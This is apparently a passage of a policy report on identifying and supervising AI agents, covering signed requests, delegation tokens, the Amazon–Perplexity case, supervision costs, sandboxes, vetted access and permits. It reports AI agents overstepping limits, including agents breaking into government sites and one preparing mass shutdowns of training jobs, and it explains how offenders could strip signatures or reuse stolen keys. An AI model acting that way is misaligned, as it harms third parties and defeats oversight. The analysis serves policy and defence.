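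A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to use the website. An operator can also drop one address and set up another. The proposal isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

The signature also isn't designed to identify a person. The August version forbids tying a signing key to a specific human, to protect privacy, and says keys should represent a role, company or automated service. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating the user. An investigator who wanted a name would have to ask the provider which customer's agent had sent the request.

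Someone who sees a signature can sometimes reuse it. A signature that covers only the shop's domain name will work on any request to that shop until it expires. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but not from a company that filters traffic for the shop. Agents can reduce the risk by also signing the page's address.

### How a user passes authority to an agent

An agent needs special permission to book a hotel room, but not to check a price. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens, which are small signed files. They would apply when, for example, a user lets an agent spend up to $200 on a room before Friday.

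The user's sign-in service issues a token that confirms the user's identity. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The hotel's website checks that all three tokens are genuine and belong together. It can then refuse bookings the user hasn't permitted, such as a $300 room or any booking on Saturday.

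If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require the website to check every link in the chain of delegation. Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they have, so the first agent could give the second a limit of $150 but not $250.

Today's systems don't identify agents well. The OAuth standard lets people give one app access to their account on another. According to the survey *AI Identity*, it assumes that a person is present to consent, and it passes authority on only once. The survey found no widely deployed token that lets a website verify a chain of delegation. This is a particular problem for agents that work on long tasks, which may need to bring in another agent when no one is there to consent.

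Delegation tokens would be useful against agents that exceed their instructions, because the website enforces the limit whatever the agent tries to do. They would be much less useful against deliberate misuse, because an offender can sign a valid token for an agent that is committing fraud, and a thief who has taken over someone's sign-in account can sign one in the victim's name.

### How many agents identify themselves

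Few AI agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. For 21, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published the network addresses they use and a stable "user-agent string", a label that software sends to identify itself but that anyone can copy. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests.

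These figures could be too low, because the researchers did not test the agents and only four developers sent substantive comments. Thirteen of the 30 agents were business tools that may often run inside one company's systems, where they have less need for a public credential. The figures are also almost a year old.

Adoption could rise quickly if a few companies made signing the default. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. DJI's default settings increased adoption of Remote ID in much the same way.

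The standards are running late. The IETF group planned to send its technical specification for approval in April 2026, but in September the document was still in its first version as an official group draft. After its first meeting, the group had concluded that it lacked a clear view of its scope, according to the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* slides.

The US standards institute, NIST, started with agents inside organisations. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project on identifying agents and controlling their access. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST had scheduled a session on next steps for November 10. The concept paper is not binding, but a later law could refer to any resulting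 standard.

### The shopping agent that Amazon could not see

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested whether American law already lets a website keep out an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release in 2025 that the agent was not welcome.

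In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) put Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string identifying its agent "at the core of the dispute". Amazon could have used such a string to block the agent. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against hacking. On March 9, 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it heard the appeal, then cancelled the order on August 4.

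The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

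Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit can still continue in the district court.

In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the court did when it describes retailers as facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The ruling does not prevent Congress from requiring agents to identify themselves,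 but hacking law is unlikely to impose that requirement without a new statute.

The case shows why a lawful agent might go unidentified. A drone pilot who turns on Remote ID loses some privacy and can keep flying, but if Perplexity had identified its agent, Amazon would have blocked it. As long as websites block agents for commercial reasons, many lawful agents will go unidentified, and offenders will be hard to pick out among them.

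The ruling also makes it less clear who is responsible. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a signature that identifies only Perplexity does not identify the person the court treated as the actor.

### Agent credentials and Remote ID compared

| | Remote ID | Signed agent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the signal? | Anyone in range with a suitable phone or receiver | The website, or a company that filters its traffic |
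| Can someone forge it? | Often, because the usual standard does not require proof of the identifier | Not without the private key, but an offender can steal a key or create a new identity |
| Who holds the register? | The FAA | Nobody centrally: operators publish their own keys, and providers keep their own customer records |
| How fast does a name come back? | Within about 48 hours in 2024, and potentially minutes with the FAA's newer search tool | The provider's domain at once, but the user's name only if the provider supplies it |
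| What does a missing signal prove? | Very little while many lawful drones don't broadcast | Almost nothing, because most web requests have no signature |

The lack of a central register matters most for tracing. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard card giving an agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. Its central registry would list the kinds of information a card can contain, not the agents themselves. Investigators would still have to ask each provider, usually with a legal demand, and the signing proposal sets no deadline for providers to answer.

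Police can't use a drone's serial number to shut it down, but an ID could help stop a harmful AI agent even if nobody knows who is using it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests using IDs to act against the particular agent causing harm. If a signed request included a session number, a website under attack could report that number, and the provider could shut down the session within minutes.

Requiring agents to identify themselves could substantially reduce the number of victims. If a victim's report led the provider to close an account after three hours, an offender running 100 operations a week would have finished about two, compared with 14 if detection took a day. This assumes the offender's requests are signed and a victim notices quickly.

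Signatures would also have helped with the Medicare breach, which the agency running the portal learned about only from OpenAI. If OpenAI had signed its agents' requests, the agency and any other organisation could have searched their own logs for OpenAI's address to see whether the agents had visited. OpenAI would still have had to work out which visits were harmful.

### Refusing requests without a signature

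Unlike police dealing with a drone, a website can refuse an unsigned request and ask the sender to try again with a signature. It doesn't have to work out whether the sender is hostile, and it can refuse a request from anywhere in the world.

People's browsers don't sign requests either, so a site that refused all unsigned requests would block people too. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, cite an estimate from the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of web traffic is automated. If a site got 500 visits from people and 500 from automated programs, and 100 of the programs signed, refusing unsigned requests would block 400 programs and all 500 people.

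The site could try to distinguish people from programs first, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look much like a person. The IETF group has excluded this problem from its work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that requiring IDs is easier for services that expect to deal only with agents. Requiring them should also be fairly easy when a user signs in or pays, since people already accept checks at those points.

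The effect on offenders depends on which signatures a site accepts. If it accepts any valid one, an offender can register a domain name for perhaps $10 and sign with a new key. If it accepts only signatures from a list of trusted providers, the offender needs an account with one of them, and the provider can monitor what the account does. The second policy is much stronger, but it would also shut out independent developers and people who run their own open-weight models, unless they could persuade each site to trust them.

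Even then, the provider must be able to sign the agent's web requests. When an agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider sends the requests and can sign every one, whatever the user wants. Claude Code, however, runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic sends the model's instructions, but the user's machine sends the requests to other sites. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 could therefore have removed any signature from its requests before sending them. A law could require providers to sign for the agents they host, but for agents on users' machines it would rely largely on the users' cooperation.

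The web is also only part of the internet. The IETF group's work covers websites meant for people and excludes interfaces built for software and connections that don't use HTTP, the web's basic protocol. An attacker who logs in to a server directly with a stolen password would not encounter the signature check.

### Copies, borders and stolen accounts

A drone is a single object with a serial number, but a provider can start thousands of copies of an agent in a minute, all signing with the same key. A website that blocks the provider's address to stop one attacker among a million users also blocks all the others.

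Session numbers would solve this if the provider kept accurate records of who had which session. The signing proposal allows them, because agents can add other signed details to a request. The provider would have to decide how long to keep the records. A number that lasted for months would also let websites track one user's agent, and a number that changed with every task would be enough to report an attack.

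Borders are a bigger obstacle to identifying agents' users than drone pilots. Most drone pilots stay close to their aircraft, so the police who see the drone usually have authority over the pilot. An agent's user, provider and victim can easily be in three different countries. If the provider is abroad, local police may need help from a foreign government to get the user's name, which could take far longer than a search of the FAA's registry. Providers in countries that don't cooperate might never answer.

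A credential can identify the wrong person if an account has been stolen. If an attacker used a stolen API key, the signature would be genuine but would lead to the customer. The signature would still help to stop the attack, because the customer could cancel the key.

Thieves might also steal the signing key itself. Meunier and Major's proposal provides no way to revoke a key. The owner can only remove it from the published list, and websites that have saved a copy of the list will keep accepting the key until they refresh that copy. In the proposal's sample, a copy can last a day, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the owner removed it.

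### Privacy and anonymity

A website that can recognise an agent can also discriminate against it. Rescorla and Barnes warn that government sites could block programs that track law enforcement, housing sites could block those that check for discrimination, and shops could block those that compare prices. They also worry that people would no longer be able to use automated tools to collect information from the web anonymously.

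Identification could also make surveillance easier. Someone who ran an agent from a personal domain would leave the same identifier on every site it visited. Customers of a large provider would be better hidden, since websites would receive only the provider's address. But the provider could see more, and police and hackers would want its records.

The privacy argument against required identification is stronger for agents than for drones. The court that upheld Remote ID reasoned that people almost always fly drones in public, but an agent's requests may reveal that its user is looking for a cancer specialist or a divorce lawyer.

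One reply is to give the website a number that changes with each task and have the provider reveal the name behind it only in response to a court order. Much like a number plate, this would keep tracing possible. Users would have to trust the provider, and the provider would have to resist improper demands. The scheme would not protect an agent collecting evidence about the government that issued the order.

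Rescorla and Barnes go further and propose anonymous credentials. An agent's operator would register with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator was a real company or charge it a fee. The anchor would then issue a signed endorsement. At a website, the agent would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else, to show that it had a valid endorsement from that anchor and had not already used it at that site in the current period. The site would then issue a credential for a limited number of requests. The credential would not reveal which of the anchor's customers was operating the agent, or whether two visits came from the same customer.

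However, a site could not use the credentials to block a particular agent or audit its behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this, and describe their design as an early draft that has not had significant security analysis. In cases of deliberate misuse, such a credential would not raise p, the offender's chance of being caught.

An identification requirement could raise c, the cost of the act, but only for some attacks. Suppose an endorsement costs $100 and allows 1,000 requests a day at each site. An offender who wanted to flood one site with 100,000 requests a day would need 100 endorsements, costing $10,000. An offender who sent 1,000 requests a day to each of 100 sites would need only one, for $100. The request limit would therefore work much better against floods of traffic than against someone quietly looking for weaknesses at many small organisations.

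A law could set different credential requirements for different actions. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. Lawmakers could require traceable credentials for those actions and let agents read public pages with an anonymous credential or none. A price-comparison agent could then stay anonymous until it bought something.

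## What would these limits cost legitimate users of agents?

An identification requirement would mainly reduce lawful users' privacy, whereas a supervision requirement would take up their time, by an amount that depends on the form of supervision. Hourly check-ins would hardly affect most people, because their agents seldom work for more than a few minutes at a time. Having to approve every action could remove nearly all the benefit of a long run. People who leave agents working overnight would bear most of the burden, and small firms would find it harder to absorb than large ones.

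### How long agents run

In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Hourly check-ins would therefore have interrupted fewer than one turn in 1,000.

A limit on the number of actions could also avoid interrupting ordinary users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average and that a typical session had about four prompts. A pause after 100 actions would rarely interrupt such a session. However, both studies measured interactive use, and the second excluded automated runs, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so these figures probably understate how common unattended work is.

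Some people use agents far more heavily than others. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee using Codex on June 11 had agents running for a combined 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily average was about 71 hours. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied. As The Next Web points out, all these statistics come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

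People also give agents large tasks. By May 2026, 70.2% of the individual users that OpenAI sampled had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had given it one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and they don't measure how long Codex ran. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in two or three hours, and so need only one or two check-ins.

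### What the long runs are worth

No published study seems to separate the value of the longest runs from that of shorter ones, but a pilot experiment provides some indirect evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. A supervision duty that took about 3.6 hours would therefore have cancelled the human time saved by using the better model.

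Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode, Claude Code's automated permission check, submitted about 25% more code changes for review. If auto mode caused the whole increase, removing it would reduce the number they submit by a fifth. But the firms that adopted it may have been the most enthusiastic users anyway, and the number of changes is a crude measure of value.

Very long runs may be worth less than the week-long test tasks reported by Kinniment and colleagues suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If Naam is right, a limit on long runs would restrict legitimate users less today than the benchmarks suggest, though it would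 restrict them more as agents improved.

### Who relies on them

Software teams are the largest group, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of traffic from its customers' software. The robotics company Nuro runs agents overnight to improve its systems' test scores, and its engineers review the proposed changes in the morning. *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks* reports that OpenAI has also seen developers leave long, hard jobs for the agent to do while they sleep.

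AI researchers also depend on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

People who are not programmers could lose the most from a rule requiring users to approve every action. By Anthropic's strictest measure, people in other occupations succeeded in about 26% of their sessions, close to the 30% for people in software jobs. An accountant can check a finished report but may not know whether a particular command is safe. A small firm without a programmer would have to hire one or approve commands that nobody there understood.

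Approval could also be much slower for some disabled users. Someone who controls a computer by voice or with a single switch might need two minutes for a request that takes another user 30 seconds. Approving 1,000 actions would take them about 33 hours. Nobody seems to have measured how long approval takes these users. A law that specified one method of approval could make agents useless to some of the people they help most.

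### A firm with 100 long tasks a week

Suppose a firm runs 100 tasks a week, each lasting ten hours and involving 1,000 actions. Its staff cost $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute. As in the earlier ten-hour example, approving an action takes 30 seconds, each of the nine hourly check-ins takes five minutes, and reading the results at the end takes half an hour.

Each of GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour runs in the UK hacking test cost $168. At that rate, the agents would cost $336 per task, or $33,600 a week. Ordinary office work could cost much more or less.

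| Duty | Staff hours a week | Cost a week | Compared with the agents' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 833 | $50,000 | 149% |
| Hourly check-ins | 75 | $4,500 | 13% |
| Review at the end | 50 | $3,000 | 9% |

Approving every action would take about 21 full-time employees. The end review would add little work, because a sensible firm already checks what the agent produces. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

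Whether the firm can afford these duties depends on what the work is worth. If ten hours of an agent's work replaces 30 hours of a person's, which fits METR's findings on agents' speed, each successful task is worth $1,800. If half the tasks succeed, the week's work is worth $90,000, which leaves $53,400 after the agents' bill and the end review. Hourly check-ins would reduce that to $48,900. Approval of every action would reduce it to $3,400, and the firm would then lose money if the success rate were slightly lower.

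The cost of approving every action also depends on how busy the agent is. The agent that managed a phone app for Bottleneck Labs averaged about 470 actions in ten hours. Claude Code is much busier in short bursts. Ten actions in a 45-second turn would be equivalent to 8,000 in ten hours. Approving every action would cost the firm $23,500 a week at the first rate and $400,000 at the second. Check-ins would cost $4,500 a week at either rate, because they depend on time rather than the number of actions.

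These figures assume that people read what they approve. If a firm's staff clicked without reading, at five seconds per approval, its weekly cost would fall from $50,000 to about $8,300, and a competitor that insisted on careful reading would be at a serious disadvantage.

### Covering fewer tasks or fewer actions

A law could apply only to some tasks, such as those that involve customers' money, or only to some actions within each task. Anthropic classified just 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, a task with 1,000 actions would include eight irreversible ones. If each one needed three minutes' thought, approval would take 24 minutes per task.

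| Share of the firm's tasks covered | Approval of every action | Hourly check-ins | Approval of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $4,500 | $2,400 |
| 25% | $12,500 | $1,125 | $600 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $225 | $120 |

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would cut the time people spend on approvals by about 95%. The remaining approvals would take roughly as long as approving every action in five of the firm's 100 tasks. Approving only irreversible actions is probably the better use of people's time, since they would review the decisions that are hardest to undo in every task.

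The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the program that picks out irreversible actions also flagged 5% of harmless ones, each task would have about 50 unnecessary requests. These would add $15,000 a week, six times the cost of the useful requests. The 0.8% figure comes from a model's judgment and averages over very different kinds of work. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

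### Waiting for someone to answer

Delay could cost the firm more than the wages for check-ins. Suppose an agent starts a ten-hour task at 5 p.m. on Monday and would finish at 3 a.m. on Tuesday without check-ins. With hourly check-ins and nobody on duty between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., it stops at 6 p.m. until the office opens. It works through Tuesday, stops again that evening with an hour of work left, and finishes at 10:05 on Wednesday morning. The check-ins take 45 minutes of staff time and delay the result by 31 hours.

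The law could reduce the delay by letting the agent continue with safe work while it waited. A coding agent, for example, could move on to another problem and leave its proposed changes for review in the morning. Holloran's agents already work like this, so a rule satisfied by review before the changes took effect would add almost no burden for Holloran.

### Large firms and small ones

A firm could also hire someone to answer check-ins at night. Covering weekday nights from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. takes 80 hours a week and costs $4,800 at the same wage. That is enough time to supervise about 100 ten-hour tasks, so a firm with that many overnight tasks would pay $48 for each. A firm with ten would pay $480 for each, more than the agent costs.

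Large firms may already have staff awake somewhere in the world at any hour. Some can also spend so much on agents that a supervisor's pay would add little to the total. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents. Having one person watch those agents around the clock would cost another $1,440 a day, or about 6% more, though one person could give each agent only a little attention.

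The rule could therefore add to an existing advantage. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes a widening gap between the firms that use AI most intensively and the rest. Small firms could share the cost by paying an outside company to answer check-ins for many clients, but that company's staff would know much less about each client's work than the client's own staff.

An exemption for small users would be simpler, but it would make the rule less effective against misuse. The extortionist who attacked 17 organisations was one person with an account, and would have looked like a very small business.

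### Defenders who have to wait

Security teams use agents for work that may need an immediate response. Suppose an agent notices an intruder at 2 a.m., but a rule requires it to get a person's approval before disconnecting the affected computer. If nobody answers until 9 a.m., the intruder has seven hours, more than twice as long as some of the break-ins Anthropic reported. An attacker with an open-weight model could ignore the rule, so the rule would slow only the defender.

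Security testing also involves some of the least supervised agents. In Anthropic's study, simulated attacks to steal passwords and gain higher access scored 8.3 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest of any group of actions. Anthropic suspected that many of the security-related actions in its data were tests. A tester who had to approve every step would cover fewer systems in a day and might miss weaknesses that a criminal's agent would find.

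How much this matters depends on the organisation. A bank probably has security staff on duty all night, but a small clinic may not. The law could let defenders' agents take reversible steps immediately, such as disconnecting a laptop, but require approval for irreversible ones, such as wiping it. An attacker could then set off false alarms to make the agent disconnect important machines. There seems to be no published estimate of how much approval rules would slow defenders overall.

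### Confining the agent

An agent that can do little damage needs fewer approvals. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files Claude Code's commands can change and which internet addresses they can reach. The agent can run commands freely within those limits but must ask before going outside them. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

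If the same reduction applied to the firm in the example, each task would need 160 approvals instead of 1,000, and the weekly cost would fall from $50,000 to $8,000. The saving for long tasks could be quite different, since Anthropic measured its own staff's use and did not break the figure down by length of run.

The FAA makes a similar trade when it waives the observer requirement for drone flights close to the ground or a building. A law on agents could drop the requirement for human approval when an agent runs inside an approved sandbox. This would reward firms for limiting what an agent can do, which is usually more reliable than asking a tired person to notice a bad command.

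Confinement has limits, though. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outside internet access can still leak data it can read, and that one with permission to change a project's files can still damage the code. The sandbox built into Claude Code restricts only commands, so some of the agent's other tools run outside it. Confinement also does little for an agent whose job is to email customers or buy supplies, because the agent has to take risky actions to do its work.

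Automated checks can reduce the number of approvals needed in cases that a sandbox can't handle. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the automated check has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If a person had to answer one three-minute question in each of those sessions, the firm in the example would spend only half an hour a week answering them. A ten-hour task would probably have more blocks than an average session, but handling them would still take far less time than approving every action.

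### Errors that supervision would catch

Supervision can also save a firm money. In the example, a person who checks in after five hours and sees that the agent has misunderstood the task can stop it and avoid paying $168 for the remaining five hours. If half the tasks would fail, and check-ins catch a third of those failures at the halfway point, they save an average of $28 per task. That offsets more than 60% of their $45 cost, before counting the benefit of restarting sooner.

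Check-ins could recover the rest of their cost by preventing damage. Anthropic describes a long session in which its agent tried to stop programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing system. The agent had also prepared deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of expensive chips. If one task in 100 would cause $10,000 of damage, and check-ins prevented half of that damage, they would save another $50 per task on average, which would more than cover their cost.

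The case for approving every action is much weaker. Approval costs $500 per task, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. For approval to pay for itself at that refusal rate, the average task would have to cause nearly $3,700 of preventable damage, and no firm would run an agent that destructive.

An automated check, not a person, caught the mass shutdown at Anthropic. The company also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not an experiment, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the difference does not prove that auto mode is safer. But it makes it harder to argue that the extra work of manual approval greatly reduces errors.

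If check-ins save a firm more than they cost, the firm has good reason to use them without a law. A legal duty changes the behaviour of firms that expect to lose money by supervising, or that don't realise they would gain. The case for making those firms pay for supervision is strongest when their agents' mistakes harm others. OpenAI could have weighed the cost of watching its research agents against its own losses, but one of those agents broke into the website of Services Australia, which had no say in how closely they were watched.

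## Could permission to run agents unsupervised be granted case by case?

A law could exempt users who show that their agents are safe to leave alone, much as the FAA waives the line-of-sight rule for individual drone operators. AI companies already vet some users before giving them models that will help with hacking, and in 2026 the US government began to influence which models companies release and to whom. Neither practice determines whether a user may run an agent unsupervised, but the companies' vetting suggests how a permit might work. Requiring a permit would restrict offenders most if the permit gave access to something they could not get without it.

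### OpenAI's programme for security work

Safeguards against hacking also block some defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were facing high refusal rates. OpenAI responded with a vetting programme that began in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak. In April the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

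The programme has two tiers. Adults, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers ordinary defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers more aggressive work such as attacking a system with its owner's permission. Individuals must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes. Organisations may have to describe their security skills, the work they plan and the account they will use.

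The conditions resemble those of an FAA waiver. According to OpenAI, approval covers a named workspace or project, and members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. The reduced restrictions stay off until an administrator turns them on. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, which should make a stolen key harder to use.

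Users approved for Red can get far more help with advanced hacking than other users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue approval.

There seems to be no public count of the applicants OpenAI has refused, or of approved users who abused their access. The company admits to one failure in its vetting, a technical fault in its identity checks that led it to remove some individuals' Blue access and ask them to apply again. Rejected applicants have little recourse, because OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The programme is also unavailable in some regions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak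 Access* that vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Daybreak gives the most trusted users a more dangerous model, with looser limits on what it will do, but it does not reduce supervision. OpenAI strongly encourages members who use its coding agent to switch from "full-access mode" to one in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before the agent takes them.

### Anthropic's restricted release

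Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought might greatly increase the risk of cyberattacks. In April 2026 it gave the model to a group of large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners could use it only for defensive work.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a breach of their software would be catastrophic for others. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The FAA mainly asks whether an applicant's plan is safe, whereas Anthropic also asked how much the public would gain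 from admitting the applicant.

The early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme had reached about one in 1,000. At a rate of 150 every eight weeks, it would take about 200 years to reach the rest.

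Anthropic planned a broader verification programme, and a public release once its safeguards were strong enough. It now offers its best models in two versions. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, the public version released in September declines high-risk security requests or passes them to another model, while vetted organisations can use the same model with looser safeguards. This seems better than limiting access to vetted organisations, because most people never need the restricted abilities.

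### Government permission to release a model

In 2026, the US government has focused on the release of models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling national security agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Sen explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers could give the government up to 30 days' access before release and help choose "trusted partners" to use a model early. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that the courts would quickly block a mandatory licence without a statute authorising it.

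Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the controls cut off the whole public until July 1. OpenAI then agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group at first. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company objected to making such arrangements the norm for future models. The limited release began on June 26, and the public got the model on July 9, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

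Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system. The White House disagrees, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Conner's view is more convincing, because a company that had just watched a competitor lose its best models would find a "request" hard to refuse.

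The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner had already warned in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, that a president could secretly give early access to one party's national committee and deny it to the other party's. Drone operators could at least read the FAA's rules, although they complained that its expectations were unclear.

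Three proposals in Congress would put government review of models into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

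SAFE AI comes closest to requiring supervision. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make developers "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But the duty would fall on developers, and neither the current arrangement nor any of the three bills would determine whether a hospital may leave an agent running overnight.

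A system for approving users would also be far larger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading AI developers, and warns that even a check on their releases would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. A regulator could not study 200,000 users as closely as it could study five companies.

### A permit for an agent

Suppose the law made agents pause every hour until a person responded. A permit could lift that requirement for one user's agents on specified jobs. Providers would issue the permits, since they can enforce them, but they would have to follow a regulator's published rules.

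| Part of the permit | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| User | A person or organisation whose identity the provider has checked, with a contact for urgent complaints |
| Tools | Actions the agent may take alone, and actions that still need approval, such as deleting data |
| Reachable systems | Network addresses that the user has proved it controls, or whose owners have agreed |
| Size | The number of agents and the longest run |
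| Logs | A record of every action, which the provider keeps for a year and the user cannot alter |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or on a change of tools, systems or ownership |
| Withdrawal | Immediate suspension on evidence of harm, then a reason within a week and a right of appeal to the regulator |

Much of the permit's protection would come from its list of systems the agent may reach. An applicant could prove control of a website by placing a code from the provider where only the owner can put it, a method that companies issuing website security certificates already use. A gateway outside the agent would then block connections to any address not on the list. The agent would have to run on the provider's servers or in an approved sandbox, because a user could remove a gateway from their own machine. OpenAI already advises Daybreak members to isolate their agents and specify which systems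 the agents may access, and the permit would require both.

Software could issue the simplest permits within minutes of an identity check. These would cover agents that can access only the applicant's own systems and still need approval for irreversible actions. A human reviewer would decide all other applications.

This design works poorly for agents that browse the public web. Few website owners would answer a request for consent, so the permit would have to allow ordinary visits to public pages. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare site got in through a public page that it had good reason to visit for its research. The provider would still need to watch these agents for signs of trouble, such as repeated refusals.

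### The hospital

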